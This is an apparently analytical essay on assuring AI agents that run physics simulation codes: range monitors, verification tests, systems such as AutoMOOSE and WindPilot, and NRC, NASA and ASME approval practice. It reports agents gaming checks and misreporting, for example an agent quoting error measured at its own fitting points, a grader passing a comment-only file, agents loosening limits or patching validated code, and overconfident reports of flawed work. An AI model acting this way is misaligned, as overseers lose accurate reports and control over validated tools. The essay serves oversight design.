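The checker should read the file that the simulator will use, because the agent's description of its settings may be wrong. WindPilot, the system that Qu and colleagues built around their agent, checks configuration files against each task's "contract", which lists what may vary and what must stay fixed. One task compares three values of ground roughness (0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 metres) at the same wind speed, wind direction, mesh and turbulence model. WindPilot opens the files for all three cases and reports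 any mismatch by file and field.

WindPilot's parser can't read settings in a separate included file or in embedded code. The parser reports when this happens, and WindPilot records anything it can't determine as "unknown". A range check also needs an "unknown" result, because otherwise a missing value could count as a pass.

Telling the agent the rules did not help much. The basic agent averaged 62.6 on 28 tasks, and it averaged 62.3 on the same tasks after Qu and colleagues put the contract in its instructions and gave it an isolated workspace. The average was 70.5, over all 30 tasks, once they added automatic checks, a review by a language model and tighter control of the agent's time. They ran each task only once per version and added all three at the same time, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Frochte and Schmidt got a much larger effect from instructions alone, but their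 rule was a single threshold that the agent could easily compare with its own errors.

### During the run

A check on inputs would have accepted the sodium loop whose side branch slowly heated to 750 °C, beyond the 600 °C limit of the data behind its heat-transfer formula. To catch this, a monitor has to check the conditions passed to each closure model in every volume at every time step.

The comparisons take little time next to solving the equations, but a full log could have 20 million entries. The monitor can keep a short record for each closure model instead: when it first left its range, where, and how far it went. If $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the limits of the data, and $s$ is the highest value the run reached, the excursion is

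$$E = \frac{s - s_{\max}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

If the data for the side branch start at 200 °C, then $E = (750-600)/400$, or about 0.38 of the tested width.

Neither $E$ nor a count of violations shows whether the excursion affects the answer. If the side branch has five of the model's 200 volumes and is out of range for half the run, only 1.25% of the formula's uses are out of range, but they could include the moment of peak temperature. A more useful test is to repeat the run twice, with the formula's output 30% higher and then 30% lower wherever the formula is out of range. If the peak temperature changes by 0.1 °C, the excursion probably doesn't matter for that quantity. If it changes by 40 °C, the run can't support a claim about the peak.

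This lets a program measure whether a prediction meets Oliver and colleagues' condition that it must not depend strongly on anything untested. But somebody has to choose the 30%, and the real error may be larger. For example, the slow-flow friction formula was about 60% too low at twice its highest tested Reynolds number.

A monitor can also check only what the code makes available. Developers with the source code can put the comparison inside the solver, but users of a closed code must rely on its output files, which record the state at intervals. If the code writes output every ten seconds, a two-second excursion has about a 20% chance of being recorded. In either case, the monitor is checking states computed by the code, which may be wrong.

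The monitor can mark the result and let the calculation continue. This follows the old RELAP5 rule that a run should reach the end, but a run no longer counts as correct just because it finished.

### After the run: testing the numerics

After a run, a program can check whether mass and energy are conserved. The amount of each in the system at the end should equal the amount at the start, plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. This check exposes programming errors, solvers that stopped too early and some physically impossible models, such as the motor that delivered almost twice the energy it received.

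An energy-balance check would not catch the error in the cooling-ball code at 800 °C. The code leaves out radiation, so the heat that should have radiated away stays in the ball. The heat the ball loses still exactly equals the heat leaving it according to the code's formula, so the check passes.

Refinement means repeating a run with smaller time steps or a finer mesh to see whether the answer settles. The cooling-ball code gives these temperatures after 30 minutes:

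| Time step | Starting at 80 °C | Starting at 800 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 50.7 °C | 419 °C |
| 5 minutes | 51.9 °C | 435 °C |
| 2.5 minutes | 52.4 °C | 441 °C |
| Exact solution of the equation | 52.9 °C | 448 °C |

In both columns the error roughly halves each time the step halves, so the run from 800 °C passes as easily as the run from 80 °C.

Conservation and refinement checks test the numerics, but they can't reveal missing physics because both compare the code with its own equations. A range check on $k$ would immediately flag the run that starts at 800 °C, even if nobody had thought of radiation, because the measurements used to determine $k$ stop at 80 °C.

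Refinement can also require a lot of computing. Halving both the time step and the cell size of a three-dimensional model takes about sixteen times as much. An agent that has searched thousands of designs can usually rerun only the few it recommends at the finer resolution.

### Known answers and independent codes

People know the answers to some cases without running a simulation. For example, the ball must eventually reach room temperature. The cooling-ball code gets this right from any starting temperature, so the test can't show whether the code handles radiation correctly.

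A limiting case can reveal missing physics if it removes the effects the code does model. A hot ball in a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, but it still cools by radiating. If the engineer sets $k$ to zero to represent the vacuum, the code predicts that the ball stays at 800 °C forever, which is clearly wrong. But anyone who thinks of trying a vacuum has almost thought of radiation already, so it would help if experts wrote down a set of such cases for each code. A program could then run them whenever an agent uses the code for something new.

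Another option is to compare the result with that of a different code. This can catch programming and setup errors, and sometimes a poor choice of closure model. But codes in the same field often share closure models and data. If two codes share an error of 8 °C and each also has an independent error of about 2 °C, their results will typically differ by only about 3 °C, which looks like good agreement.

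The urban-wind references are an even weaker test of physics, because they come from the same code that the agent used. Manna and colleagues' comparison of AutoMOOSE's runs with runs that people had set up in MOOSE has the same weakness. The growth rates typically differed by 3.4%, which is good evidence that the agent set up the simulations properly, but the comparison doesn't test the equations in MOOSE.

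When an agent checks its own work, it also matters that the check uses data the agent didn't use to produce the result. *OSWorld-Science* includes a task where agents line up a radar image with an ordinary photograph of the same place. Claude Fable 5.1 matched four points and reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels, measured at those same four points. The error at 104 other points was 216 pixels.

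### AutoMOOSE's falsification tests

AutoMOOSE passes every completed run to an agent called the Skeptic, which tries to show that the result breaks a physical law. Manna and colleagues tried the system on grain growth in copper and on an iron-chromium alloy that separates into a chromium-rich part and an iron-rich part. For the alloy, the Skeptic checks that the total amount of chromium drifts by at most one part in 100,000, that the free energy falls, and that the two parts approach their known equilibrium compositions.

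The one reported run passed. The amount of chromium drifted by 0.63 parts in 100,000, and the compositions reached 82.6% and 23.9% chromium, against targets of 82.3% and 23.6%. The chromium and energy tests check properties that follow exactly from the equations, so they are strict tests of the solver, but they would still pass if the energy formula described the wrong alloy.

Grain growth has a looser test. Theory says that the number of grains $N$ should fall according to

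$$\frac{1}{N(t)}-\frac{1}{N_0}=\tilde{k}\,t,$$

so a graph of $1/N$ against time should be a straight line. The Skeptic rejects a run if $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line, is below 0.90. It also rejects a run that starts with the wrong number of grains, gains grains or fails to reach its end time.

In a benchmark of 25 tasks, all the input files were valid, 19 runs finished with the grains growing as expected, and the Skeptic accepted 15. Those 15 were exactly the ones that passed the benchmark's preset criteria, and Manna and colleagues present this match as independent confirmation. But the criteria also required completion and an $R^2$ of at least 0.90, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

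Six of the ten rejected runs had not completed. Manna and colleagues write that the rest coarsened correctly but fell just below the $R^2$ threshold. The benchmark therefore contains no clear case of the Skeptic catching a completed run with wrong physics.

The threshold can also reject good runs. In a separate demonstration at 450 K, a simulation started with 15 grains and ended with 13, so its graph has only three levels. With evenly spaced readings, such a graph cannot have an $R^2$ above about 0.89, however well the run follows the theory. The agent's run had an $R^2$ of 0.749, and a human-written run at the same temperature had 0.750. At 600 K, the human-written run had 0.804. The Skeptic's rule would reject both human-written runs. Testing the rule on accepted simulations beforehand would have exposed this problem.

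In its largest test, AutoMOOSE generated 1,000 runs and used them to recover the activation energy, which sets how strongly growth speeds up with temperature. After a correction for the limited number of grains, the result was 0.228 electronvolts, compared with 0.230 in the input files. This is verification in the sense used here, though Manna and colleagues call it a validation, because the simulations would have reproduced the input value just as closely if it were wrong for copper.

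AutoMOOSE can also correct some failed runs and test them again, up to three times. The limit is sensible because each retry gives a bad run another chance to pass by luck. If a bad run has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (the first attempt and three retries). The log should show how many attempts each result took.

### Programs first, language models second

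In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had agents write closure models that predict how brain tissue, rubber and pig skin resist stretching. One agent, the Creator, writes the code for a small neural network. A second, the Inspector, reads the code and checks it against nine physical rules. For example, stretching a sample and returning it to its original shape must not create energy, and rotating the whole sample must not change its stored energy.

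The researchers then ran a separate set of numerical tests, which try many deformations and look for a violation. The share of finished models that passed all of them was:

| Language model | Creator alone | Creator and Inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% |

Without an Inspector, about one in ten of Opus's models and more than half of Kimi's broke a physical rule. The Inspector halved Opus's failure rate, but two in five of Kimi's finished models still failed.

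The numerical tests could have stopped all the remaining failures, because a failure was defined by those tests. Tacke and colleagues left them out of the main experiment to see what the language models understood. An organisation that wants valid models does not have that reason to leave the tests out, and should run them on every model.

A model can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. In principle, a formula that predicted zero stress for every stretch would satisfy all nine rules for the incompressible materials in this study. Only measurements can rule out such a formula, and for brain tissue the researchers had just 17 data points for each type of loading.

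A language model is more useful for questions that a program can't settle. In WindPilot, a language model reviews a package only after it passes checks by programs. The reviewer sent back 48 of the 57 packages it reviewed. In one of them, a study of wind over heated ground, it found that the heat flow at the ground didn't match the contract, which the programs had missed. The agent corrected the heat flow and reran all three cases.

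That study scored 85, compared with 60 for the basic agent. The extra points were for raw evidence and for figures that the scoring program could reproduce. Qu and colleagues give the full scoring for a similar task, in which the remaining 15 points are for agreeing with the reference solution. So the repaired study was probably easy to check but still disagreed with the reference.

WindPilot allowed at most two reviews per task, and the reviewer gave approval only nine times, so at least 21 of the 30 final packages went out without approval. A system that runs out of reviews should record that on the result.

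WindPilot raised the number of tasks that earned points for their numerical results from six to 17, and the average score from 62.5 to 72.5. The 95% interval for the gain in score is 3.6 to 16.7 points. The agent also needed an average of 105 steps instead of 130. Most of the improvement came from tasks about the incoming wind and other boundary conditions. On the 16 tasks that needed longer flow simulations, the average score rose only from 67.4 to 68.6.

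Most of the errors WindPilot's programs found were clerical. Of 101 distinct errors, 62 were missing or unreadable files, and only two were values beyond a stated threshold. Fixing the records is worthwhile because nobody can check a result without them, but it doesn't show that the physics is correct.

### A range check for a Crater-like formula

AutoMOOSE, WindPilot and the Creator-Inspector pair check numerics, records and general physical laws. None of them compares a run with the list of experiments that validated the code. A wrapper, a small program between the agent and the simulation code, could do this. It would take the agent's inputs, run the code and return the result with a mark showing how the run compares with that list.

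For a formula like Crater, which predicts how deep debris will penetrate a tile, the agent supplies the debris's diameter, length, density and speed. The wrapper calculates the length-to-diameter ratio and, treating the debris as a cylinder, the volume. It then compares every value with the stored limits. A value is "near" a limit if it is within 10% of it, on either side.

| Quantity | Stored limits | Run A | Run B | Run C |
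| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Length (inches) | none | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Length-to-diameter ratio | 1 to 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Density (lb per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| Mark | | Inside | Near | Outside |

The result as a whole gets the worst mark given to any quantity. In run C, every value the agent entered is acceptable, and only the derived volume shows that the debris is almost four times as large as any in the tests.

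The limits also conflict with each other. Any cylinder wider than about 1.56 inches exceeds the 3-cubic-inch volume limit, even at the smallest permitted length. If the test projectiles were cylinders, no test covered the part of the diameter range from 1.56 to 2.0 inches. It is therefore better to store the individual tests and have a program compute the limits from them. The wrapper can then also use the distance measures described earlier to detect untested combinations that fall within the limits.

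The wrapper should also check values looked up for the formula, such as the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Corrections, such as the one the *Columbia* team made for Crater's supposed conservatism, need their own stored limits.

The "near" band exists because old limits are rarely exact and optimisers tend to finish at the edge of the allowed range. The label does not mean the result is nearly as good as one inside the limits. Where engineers know the physics changes just past a limit, as it does when smooth pipe flow turns turbulent, they should mark everything beyond it as outside.

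A fourth mark, "unknown", covers quantities with no stored limit and materials that don't appear in the tests. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the result should treat "unknown" like "outside" until somebody finds the missing information.

### Keeping the mark attached

The predicted depth is usually an input to later calculations. An engineer subtracts it from the tile's thickness, uses the remaining thickness to calculate how hot the metal underneath gets, and decides whether the vehicle can land. If the depth is outside the tested regime, that decision relies on an untested prediction. The wrapper should therefore return the depth with its mark, the reasons for the mark, the versions of the code and the limits, and an identifier. Each later calculation then passes on the worst mark among its inputs, together with the reasons.

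When a summary combines many runs, it should say how many were outside the tested regime. If three runs out of 100 were outside, that count is more informative than marking the average of all 100 "outside". For a search, the report should also say whether the recommended design was itself inside, because the count alone can be badly misleading. An agent could truthfully report that 99% of 10,000 designs were inside and still recommend one of the 100 that weren't. The earlier calculations showed that the top-scoring design will often be one of those.

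Surrogates can also lose the marks that show which runs were outside the tested regime. A network trained on the depths alone will fit a smooth curve through all the results without distinguishing runs inside the regime from runs outside it. The training data should include each run's mark so that users can check whether a prediction relies mainly on runs outside the regime.

The weakest point is where the agent writes its report, because a figure it types itself, such as "1.3 inches", loses its mark. The agent can instead insert the result's identifier and let another program print the number with its mark. A final check can then compare every figure in the report with the stored results. This would also expose an agent that had copied the formula into its own code, which is easy when the formula is one line long, because the resulting figures would have no identifiers.

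WindPilot already does part of this by comparing reported tables with the raw output item by item. In one task, the simulation had recorded wind velocity at 52 points and 20 times, but the agent's table held only one value per point for each direction. WindPilot reported the missing times, and the agent rebuilt the table from the raw data.

WindPilot also stores a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change. When it tidies a file, it updates the hash only if the old one matched the file before the change, so a broken link between a result and its source stays visible.

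### Who supplies the limits

Some of an old code's limits are in test reports or manuals, and others exist only in the memory of people who used it. Each stored limit should include its source, because a range taken from a list of experiments deserves more trust than an engineer's recollection, though a recollection is still better than having no limit.

Many entries for a code like RELAP5 would be "unknown" at first, and a wrapper that returned "unknown" for every run would be useless. It makes sense to start with the quantities that most affect a study's answer. If the answer depends mainly on five of the code's dozens of closure models, an engineer can research those five first.

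An agent can help by finding the limits in the old documents. AutoSAM's agent found 45 of the 51 items it needed in PDF text. At that rate, if misses were independent, it would find all of a set of ten limits about 29% of the time. A missed limit does little harm because the wrapper returns "unknown", but a wrong one is much worse because the wrapper can then mark an untested run as "inside". The agent should therefore attach the page and passage for each limit, and a person should check the limit against the original.

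A program can first catch some of the mistakes by checking that every validation experiment falls inside the limits and that each limit matches the most extreme experiment on record. Crater's 2-inch diameter limit would fail the second check if all the projectiles were cylinders of 3 cubic inches or less.

### Why the agent should not be able to edit them

Research agents spend much of their time fixing files until a run succeeds. An agent can treat a range warning as another fault and raise the limit because that is the quickest fix, without intending to deceive anyone. A search that rewards designs marked "inside" makes this worse, because changing the limit is an easier way to improve the score than changing the design.

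Agents can also satisfy a check without doing what it was meant to ensure. One of the graders in *OSWorld-Science* tested whether an agent's program was at least 300 bytes long. It accepted a 639-byte file that contained only comments.

The agent should therefore have permission to read the limits but not change them, and the wrapper should run as a separate service outside the agent's workspace. Existing systems separate roles in this way. Qu and colleagues loaded their reference solutions and scoring programs only after the agent had stopped. In AutoMOOSE, only one of the six agents can start a simulation, and the Skeptic can reject a result but can't repair it.

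If the agent can read the limits, an optimiser can settle just inside every one of them, at a combination nobody has tested. Hiding the limits would be worse in most cases, because the agent couldn't plan a study that stays within the tested conditions. A reasonable compromise is to show the limits but hold back some of the test results, so that a program can compare the code's output with them later.

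Sometimes the agent will be right that a limit is too narrow, perhaps because it has found a test report that nobody entered. It should be able to propose a change and attach the evidence for a person to judge. If the person accepts the change, the wrapper can mark the earlier results again under the new limits and keep the old marks in the log, so that a reviewer can see which conclusions depended on the change.

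## Human review, approval limits and accountability

Someone has to decide whether to accept the wider limits an agent proposes, and someone has to be accountable for decisions based on its runs. Fields that use simulation codes for high-stakes decisions settled these questions for human analysts long ago. Their rules differ most on what happens when an analyst runs a code outside its tested regime. The NRC expects a new review, while NASA allows the result if it carries a warning.

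### Approving a method instead of a code

NRC approvals apply to an "evaluation model", which is the code together with the input values, assumptions, options and procedures needed to analyse a particular accident. NRC staff also review general-purpose codes such as RELAP5, but a company still has to show that the code suits its plant and the accident being analysed.

Regulatory Guide 1.203 gives developers an accepted way to build and test an evaluation model. The notice that announced it, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), states that a proposal to use an unapproved model should trigger a review. The instructions for NRC staff are in a companion chapter, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005).

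Reviewers should check that each closure model is valid over the full range of the accident's conditions, and that developers have compared it with experiments over that range. The chapter's example is the formula for how a ball cools, which fails once radiation becomes significant.

Developers must compare the code with every important measurement from a test, not just the quantity of interest, because errors can cancel and produce a good match on that quantity. In one set of large-break calculations, the code predicted the peak cladding temperature well but not the amount of steam in the core.

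Reviewers also confirm that either the code stops with an error message when an input is missing or outside an acceptable range, or an independent person checks the inputs for the same problems. This check doesn't cover conditions that the code computes later in the run, so developers have to show in advance that their tests cover the whole accident.

The company therefore has to prove that its evidence covers the proposed use, and NRC staff have to agree. The chapter is guidance, so a company can propose another way to meet the underlying regulations.

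### Thirteen conditions on one reactor model

The draft *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (NRC), which NRC records date to January 2025, shows how specific an approval can be. In it, NRC staff evaluated NuScale Power's method for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents in the NPM-20, a small reactor. The method uses NRELAP5, the company's modified version of RELAP5. The draft isn't an official NRC position, and an NRC form (2025) refers to a later revision of the method.

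The staff found the method acceptable subject to thirteen limitations and conditions. An agent could easily breach several of them:

| Condition in the draft | How an agent could breach it |
| --- | --- |
| NRELAP5 version 1.7 only, unless an approved process changes it | Patching the source code to stop a crash |
| Only accidents in which water stays above the fuel and the fuel stays below its critical heat flux | Simulating a more severe accident |
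| One heat-flux formula only within its listed range | Trying a higher flow rate |
| Only a few kinds of analysis, which exclude long-term cooling | Reusing the model for the days after the accident |
| Only the NPM-20 | Changing the reactor's design |

Critical heat flux is the point at which steam blankets the fuel and cooling suddenly gets much worse. NuScale's method has no models for later effects on the fuel's cladding, such as swelling and oxidation. If the calculated water level falls below the top of the fuel, the approval no longer covers the run. The water level is one of the code's outputs, so nobody can check this condition beforehand, but a monitor could catch it during the run.

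The approval depends on the reactor design as well as on the range of operating conditions. NuScale's NPM-20 produces 250 megawatts of heat, compared with 160 for the company's earlier design. Although both have 37 fuel assemblies and the same major dimensions, applying this revision of the method to the earlier design requires a separate NRC review. An agent searching for a better reactor could therefore fall outside the approval with its first design change, even if every temperature and pressure stayed within range.

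The staff also examined NuScale's use of a critical heat flux formula based on measurements under steady conditions. In the accident, the pressure can fall by more than 100 pounds per square inch every second. Checking temperature, pressure and flow against their tested ranges would not have revealed this extrapolation. The question arose because somebody knew about an old NRC review of another code, in which some formulas used this way predicted the timing of critical heat flux well and others failed to predict it at all. An agent with access to the NRC's archive might have raised it too. The staff accepted NuScale's formula after the company submitted more information.

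### NASA's warning label

NASA's rules for models grew out of the *Columbia* inquiry. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that the agency's head set up the Diaz Team to work out which of the inquiry's findings applied across NASA. One result was a standard for models, and the current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements.

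One of them requires analysts either to stay within the model's permitted uses and tested regime or to attach a warning to the results. The warning must state the type of limit exceeded, how far the run exceeded it, and how this could affect the results.

Anyone who reports results to decision makers must warn them about broken assumptions, error messages, known defects and waived requirements, and give at least a rough idea of the effect of each. They must also give the uncertainty or state clearly that no estimate is available, and warn decision makers when evidence is missing.

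For an agent's runs, a wrapper could automatically record which tested limits were exceeded and by how much. The effect on the results is harder to fill in. The *Columbia* team could have entered its belief that Crater was conservative. Someone outside the team doing the analysis needs to challenge the entry on effect in particular.

At NASA, project managers must identify the people responsible for meeting each requirement, and those people must explain any they don't meet. A senior engineering official, the delegated Technical Authority, is particularly responsible for seven of the requirements, including judging whether a model suits its proposed use.

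NASA's standard sets no minimum score for the quality of the evidence. Analysts must assess and report that quality, and the project decides how good it has to be. The standard doesn't require technical reviews, only a record of any that take place, and it applies to a project only if the project's own directives call for it.

### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard (2018), written for medical devices, has engineers first state the question the model will help to answer and what part the model will play in the decision. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, based on how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. NASA suggests the same two factors for deciding which models its standard should cover.

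Suppose an agent calculates that a sodium loop will peak at 540 °C. If a technician needs the figure only to choose a thermometer, and the loop shuts itself down at 550 °C, a modest test record may be enough. If the same run is the only reason for leaving out the shutdown system, the figure needs much stronger evidence.

When the proposed use differs from the tests, V&V 40 requires engineers to assess how relevant the test conditions and the quantity of interest still are. They may go beyond the tests if they can justify the difference, and higher risk requires a stronger justification. The team should set its targets for the evidence before gathering it.

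That order is hard to keep with agents, because they produce many results before anyone knows what the results will be used for. A figure from a rough search could appear in a safety report months later, and someone would then have to reassess the evidence for that new use.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar approach in draft guidance on AI models whose outputs support decisions about drugs. The guidance addresses the credibility of the AI model. For an agent that runs a physics code, a regulator would also need evidence about the code.

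Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, has a scorecard called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano published it in 2007. People rate a simulation from 0 to 3 on six elements: geometry, physics models, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty analysis. A 0 means they are relying on judgement, with little or no formal assessment. For a 3, independent reviewers must have examined the work, and the physics models need a sound basis for extrapolation. A low score doesn't rule out using the simulation, so a manager still has to decide whether a 1 is good enough for the purpose at hand.

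An agent could fill in this scorecard for every run, but it would then be rating its own work.

### What changes when the user is an agent

The NRC expects a company's quality programme to train the people who perform analyses. NASA recommends training them in a model's limits and in how to recognise unrealistic results. Certifying a person is useful because people's skills usually change slowly. However, the engineer who ran Crater for *Columbia* was certified and still had little experience with it.

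An agent's abilities can change from one day to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on the heated-plate tasks with more reasoning, so a certificate that named only the model would be close to meaningless. An agent's qualification should name the model version, reasoning setting, instructions and tools, and should lapse when any of them changes.

Change control is a bigger problem. Developers must run their validation tests on the frozen version of the model that they submit to the NRC, because even small changes can affect results unexpectedly. If an agent patches a physics code to get past a crash, it is no longer running the code that was validated. Each of Google's repairs to its solar-panel code would have ended an approval tied to a specific version. Approval can also depend on the plant model, as in NuScale's condition, which names a particular revision of that model as well as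 the version of NRELAP5.

Developers can restore the validated status by retesting. For a small change, such as a new drag formula, NRC reviewers may accept two subsets of the original tests, one covering the affected physics and one confirming that nothing else has changed. The NRC added this graded approach to its draft guide after companies complained about the burden.

Agents could reduce that burden further by rerunning all the validation cases, instead of a subset, after every patch. An agent should not be able to choose the cases or the pass marks, and a person should approve each new version.

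NASA requires analysts to record a run's inputs and their origin, the reasons for the set-up, and any warning or error messages with an explanation of each. An agent can easily record all this, but nobody can read the logs of thousands of runs a day, and an agent's explanation of a warning may be wrong. A program could group identical warnings so that a person checks each explanation only once.

The NRC looks for independent review by experts who were not directly involved in developing the model. A second agent built on the same language model is a poor substitute. If an agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of serious problems, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, together they miss just over 5%. Choosing a different company's model may not be enough, because Frochte and Schmidt found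 models from four companies making the same mistake.

### Eight projects where people became the checkers

Scientists who use coding agents already spend much of their time checking the agents' work. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects accounts of eight projects in which agents maintained, sped up or rewrote scientific software, mostly for genomics. In seven of them, people put most of their effort into defining what counted as a correct result and checking for it. OpenAI's July 2026 summary, published under the same title, adds that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors.

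Many of those errors were hard to see in the output. Agents changed numerical defaults and silently skipped cases, but the results looked plausible. In one project, an agent added defective methods to a statistics package. The overall results seemed reasonable, and the team found the defects only when it ran more demanding tests.

The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing. An agent cut its running time by 31% with almost no human help after the first instruction. The agent built its own tests, but the new program's output had to match the old one's byte for byte.

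Most of the other teams also had something to compare their work with. One rewrote STAR, a widely used program of more than 20,000 lines that matches RNA sequences to a genome. The new version agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast sequences. Getting past 90% required tracing individual sequences through both programs to find where they diverged.

The checks could also be wrong. In a project that inserts mutations into sequencing data, a faulty audit reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the program to fix it. A false warning that a simulation is outside its tested range could similarly lead an agent to change a validated physics code.

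These are selected success stories. The teams did the work before anyone planned the report and supplied their own figures, which Li and colleagues did not fully reproduce. OpenAI sells one of the agents, but the finding that people had to do the checking is more believable because it doesn't make the product look better.

The same methods will matter for the Department of Energy's plan to translate old Fortran codes. If a translated code reproduces the original's output on every validation case, there is good reason to apply the original's test record to it. Agreement on 99.8% of cases would be less reassuring, because the remaining 0.2% might include a case that calculates the peak temperature in an accident.

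Li and colleagues also warn that easy rewrites could divide users and reviewers among many similar programs, none of them checked well enough to use. The risk is especially high for legacy codes such as RELAP5, because much of the trust in RELAP5 comes from many people finding faults in the same program. Li and colleagues recommend involving a program's existing maintainers early and agreeing on who will maintain the new version.

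### Assurance in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission will raise these questions on a much larger scale. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes agents that develop hypotheses, run simulations, carry out experiments and manage production. The department plans open tools and benchmarks to test each AI model's robustness, generalizability, scientific validity and safety. It will also list all models and agents in a searchable repository, with a card describing each.

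Those plans mainly concern the AI models. The fact sheet has no rule for runs outside a simulation code's tested regime and names nobody who would approve them. It is a short document, though, and may omit rules that exist elsewhere. The repository would be a good place for such rules. Each simulation code could have a card listing its approved version and its tested regime for each quantity of interest, and each agent's card could list the codes the agent has qualified to use.

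### Reviewing 10,000 runs a day

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and 2% of them are outside the tested regime. An automatic check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The number of flags is

$$200\times 0.95 + 9{,}800\times 0.03 = 190 + 294 = 484.$$

Only 190 of the flags are real, or 39%, and the check misses 10 runs.

At ten minutes per flag, reviewing all of them takes 81 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten people. These reviewers would see about three false alarms for every two real flags and would probably start to dismiss flags too quickly. If they dismissed one real flag in ten, they would lose 19, almost twice as many as the check missed. Grouping the flags by cause would help, because if one stored limit is too tight, correcting it could remove a large share of each day's false alarms.

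Reviewing a random tenth of the flags takes only eight hours but leaves about 171 real ones unexamined. Such a sample is more useful for measuring how many flags are false. Sampling the 9,516 runs without a flag is a poor way to measure how many bad runs the check misses, because only 10 of them are bad. A reviewer would have to examine about 2,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting runs known to be outside the regime and counting how many the check catches would be much quicker.

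The third option is to review only results that are used in a decision. Suppose there are 20 of these a day, and a reviewer spends an hour on each, flagged or not.

| What people review | Items per day | Hours per day | Runs outside the regime that they examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every flag | 484 | 81 | 190 of 200 |
| A random tenth of the flags | 48 | 8 | About 19 of 200 |
| Every result that reaches a decision | 20 | 20 | All those used directly in a decision |

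Results without a flag need review too, because a search picks results by score and may favour runs outside the regime. If 10 of the 20 results are outside it, the check passes, on average, 0.5 of those and 9.7 of the 10 inside. About one in 20 of the results that pass is then outside the regime, compared with about one in 950 of all the day's runs that pass. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that a result is inside the regime when a search has selected it, even though the check's error rates haven't changed.

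People's time is best spent reviewing results when a decision depends on them, provided that reviewers can trace each result back to everything it relied on, including any surrogate model and the runs that trained it. The reviewer can then sign for the code version, the range marks, and the reason for trusting anything outside the tested regime, rather than for all 10,000 runs, which nobody could meaningfully do.

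### Leaving room for exploration

Researchers may object that strict limits would stop exploratory work. Experiments cluster around designs that people have already built, so an agent confined to the tested regime would tend to recommend similar designs. Formal approval is also slow. NuScale submitted its revised method in January 2023, and the NRC staff's draft evaluation came two years later.

The objection is a good argument against requiring NRC-style approval for every run, but a weaker one against labelling, since NASA already lets analysts go outside the tested regime if the results carry a warning. Attaching the labels would take researchers very little effort. An agent could explore freely and use untested results to choose its next runs or propose experiments. Before anyone used such a result to set a safety limit or build something, a named person would have to approve it for that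 purpose, based on new measurements or a physical argument like the one for the warm damper.

Exploratory results can do harm without reaching an approval step. If a code wrongly predicts that a promising design will overheat, the agent drops the design, and nobody has a reason to review the run. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having reviewers examine a few rejected designs each week, starting with those rejected only because of results from outside the tested regime.
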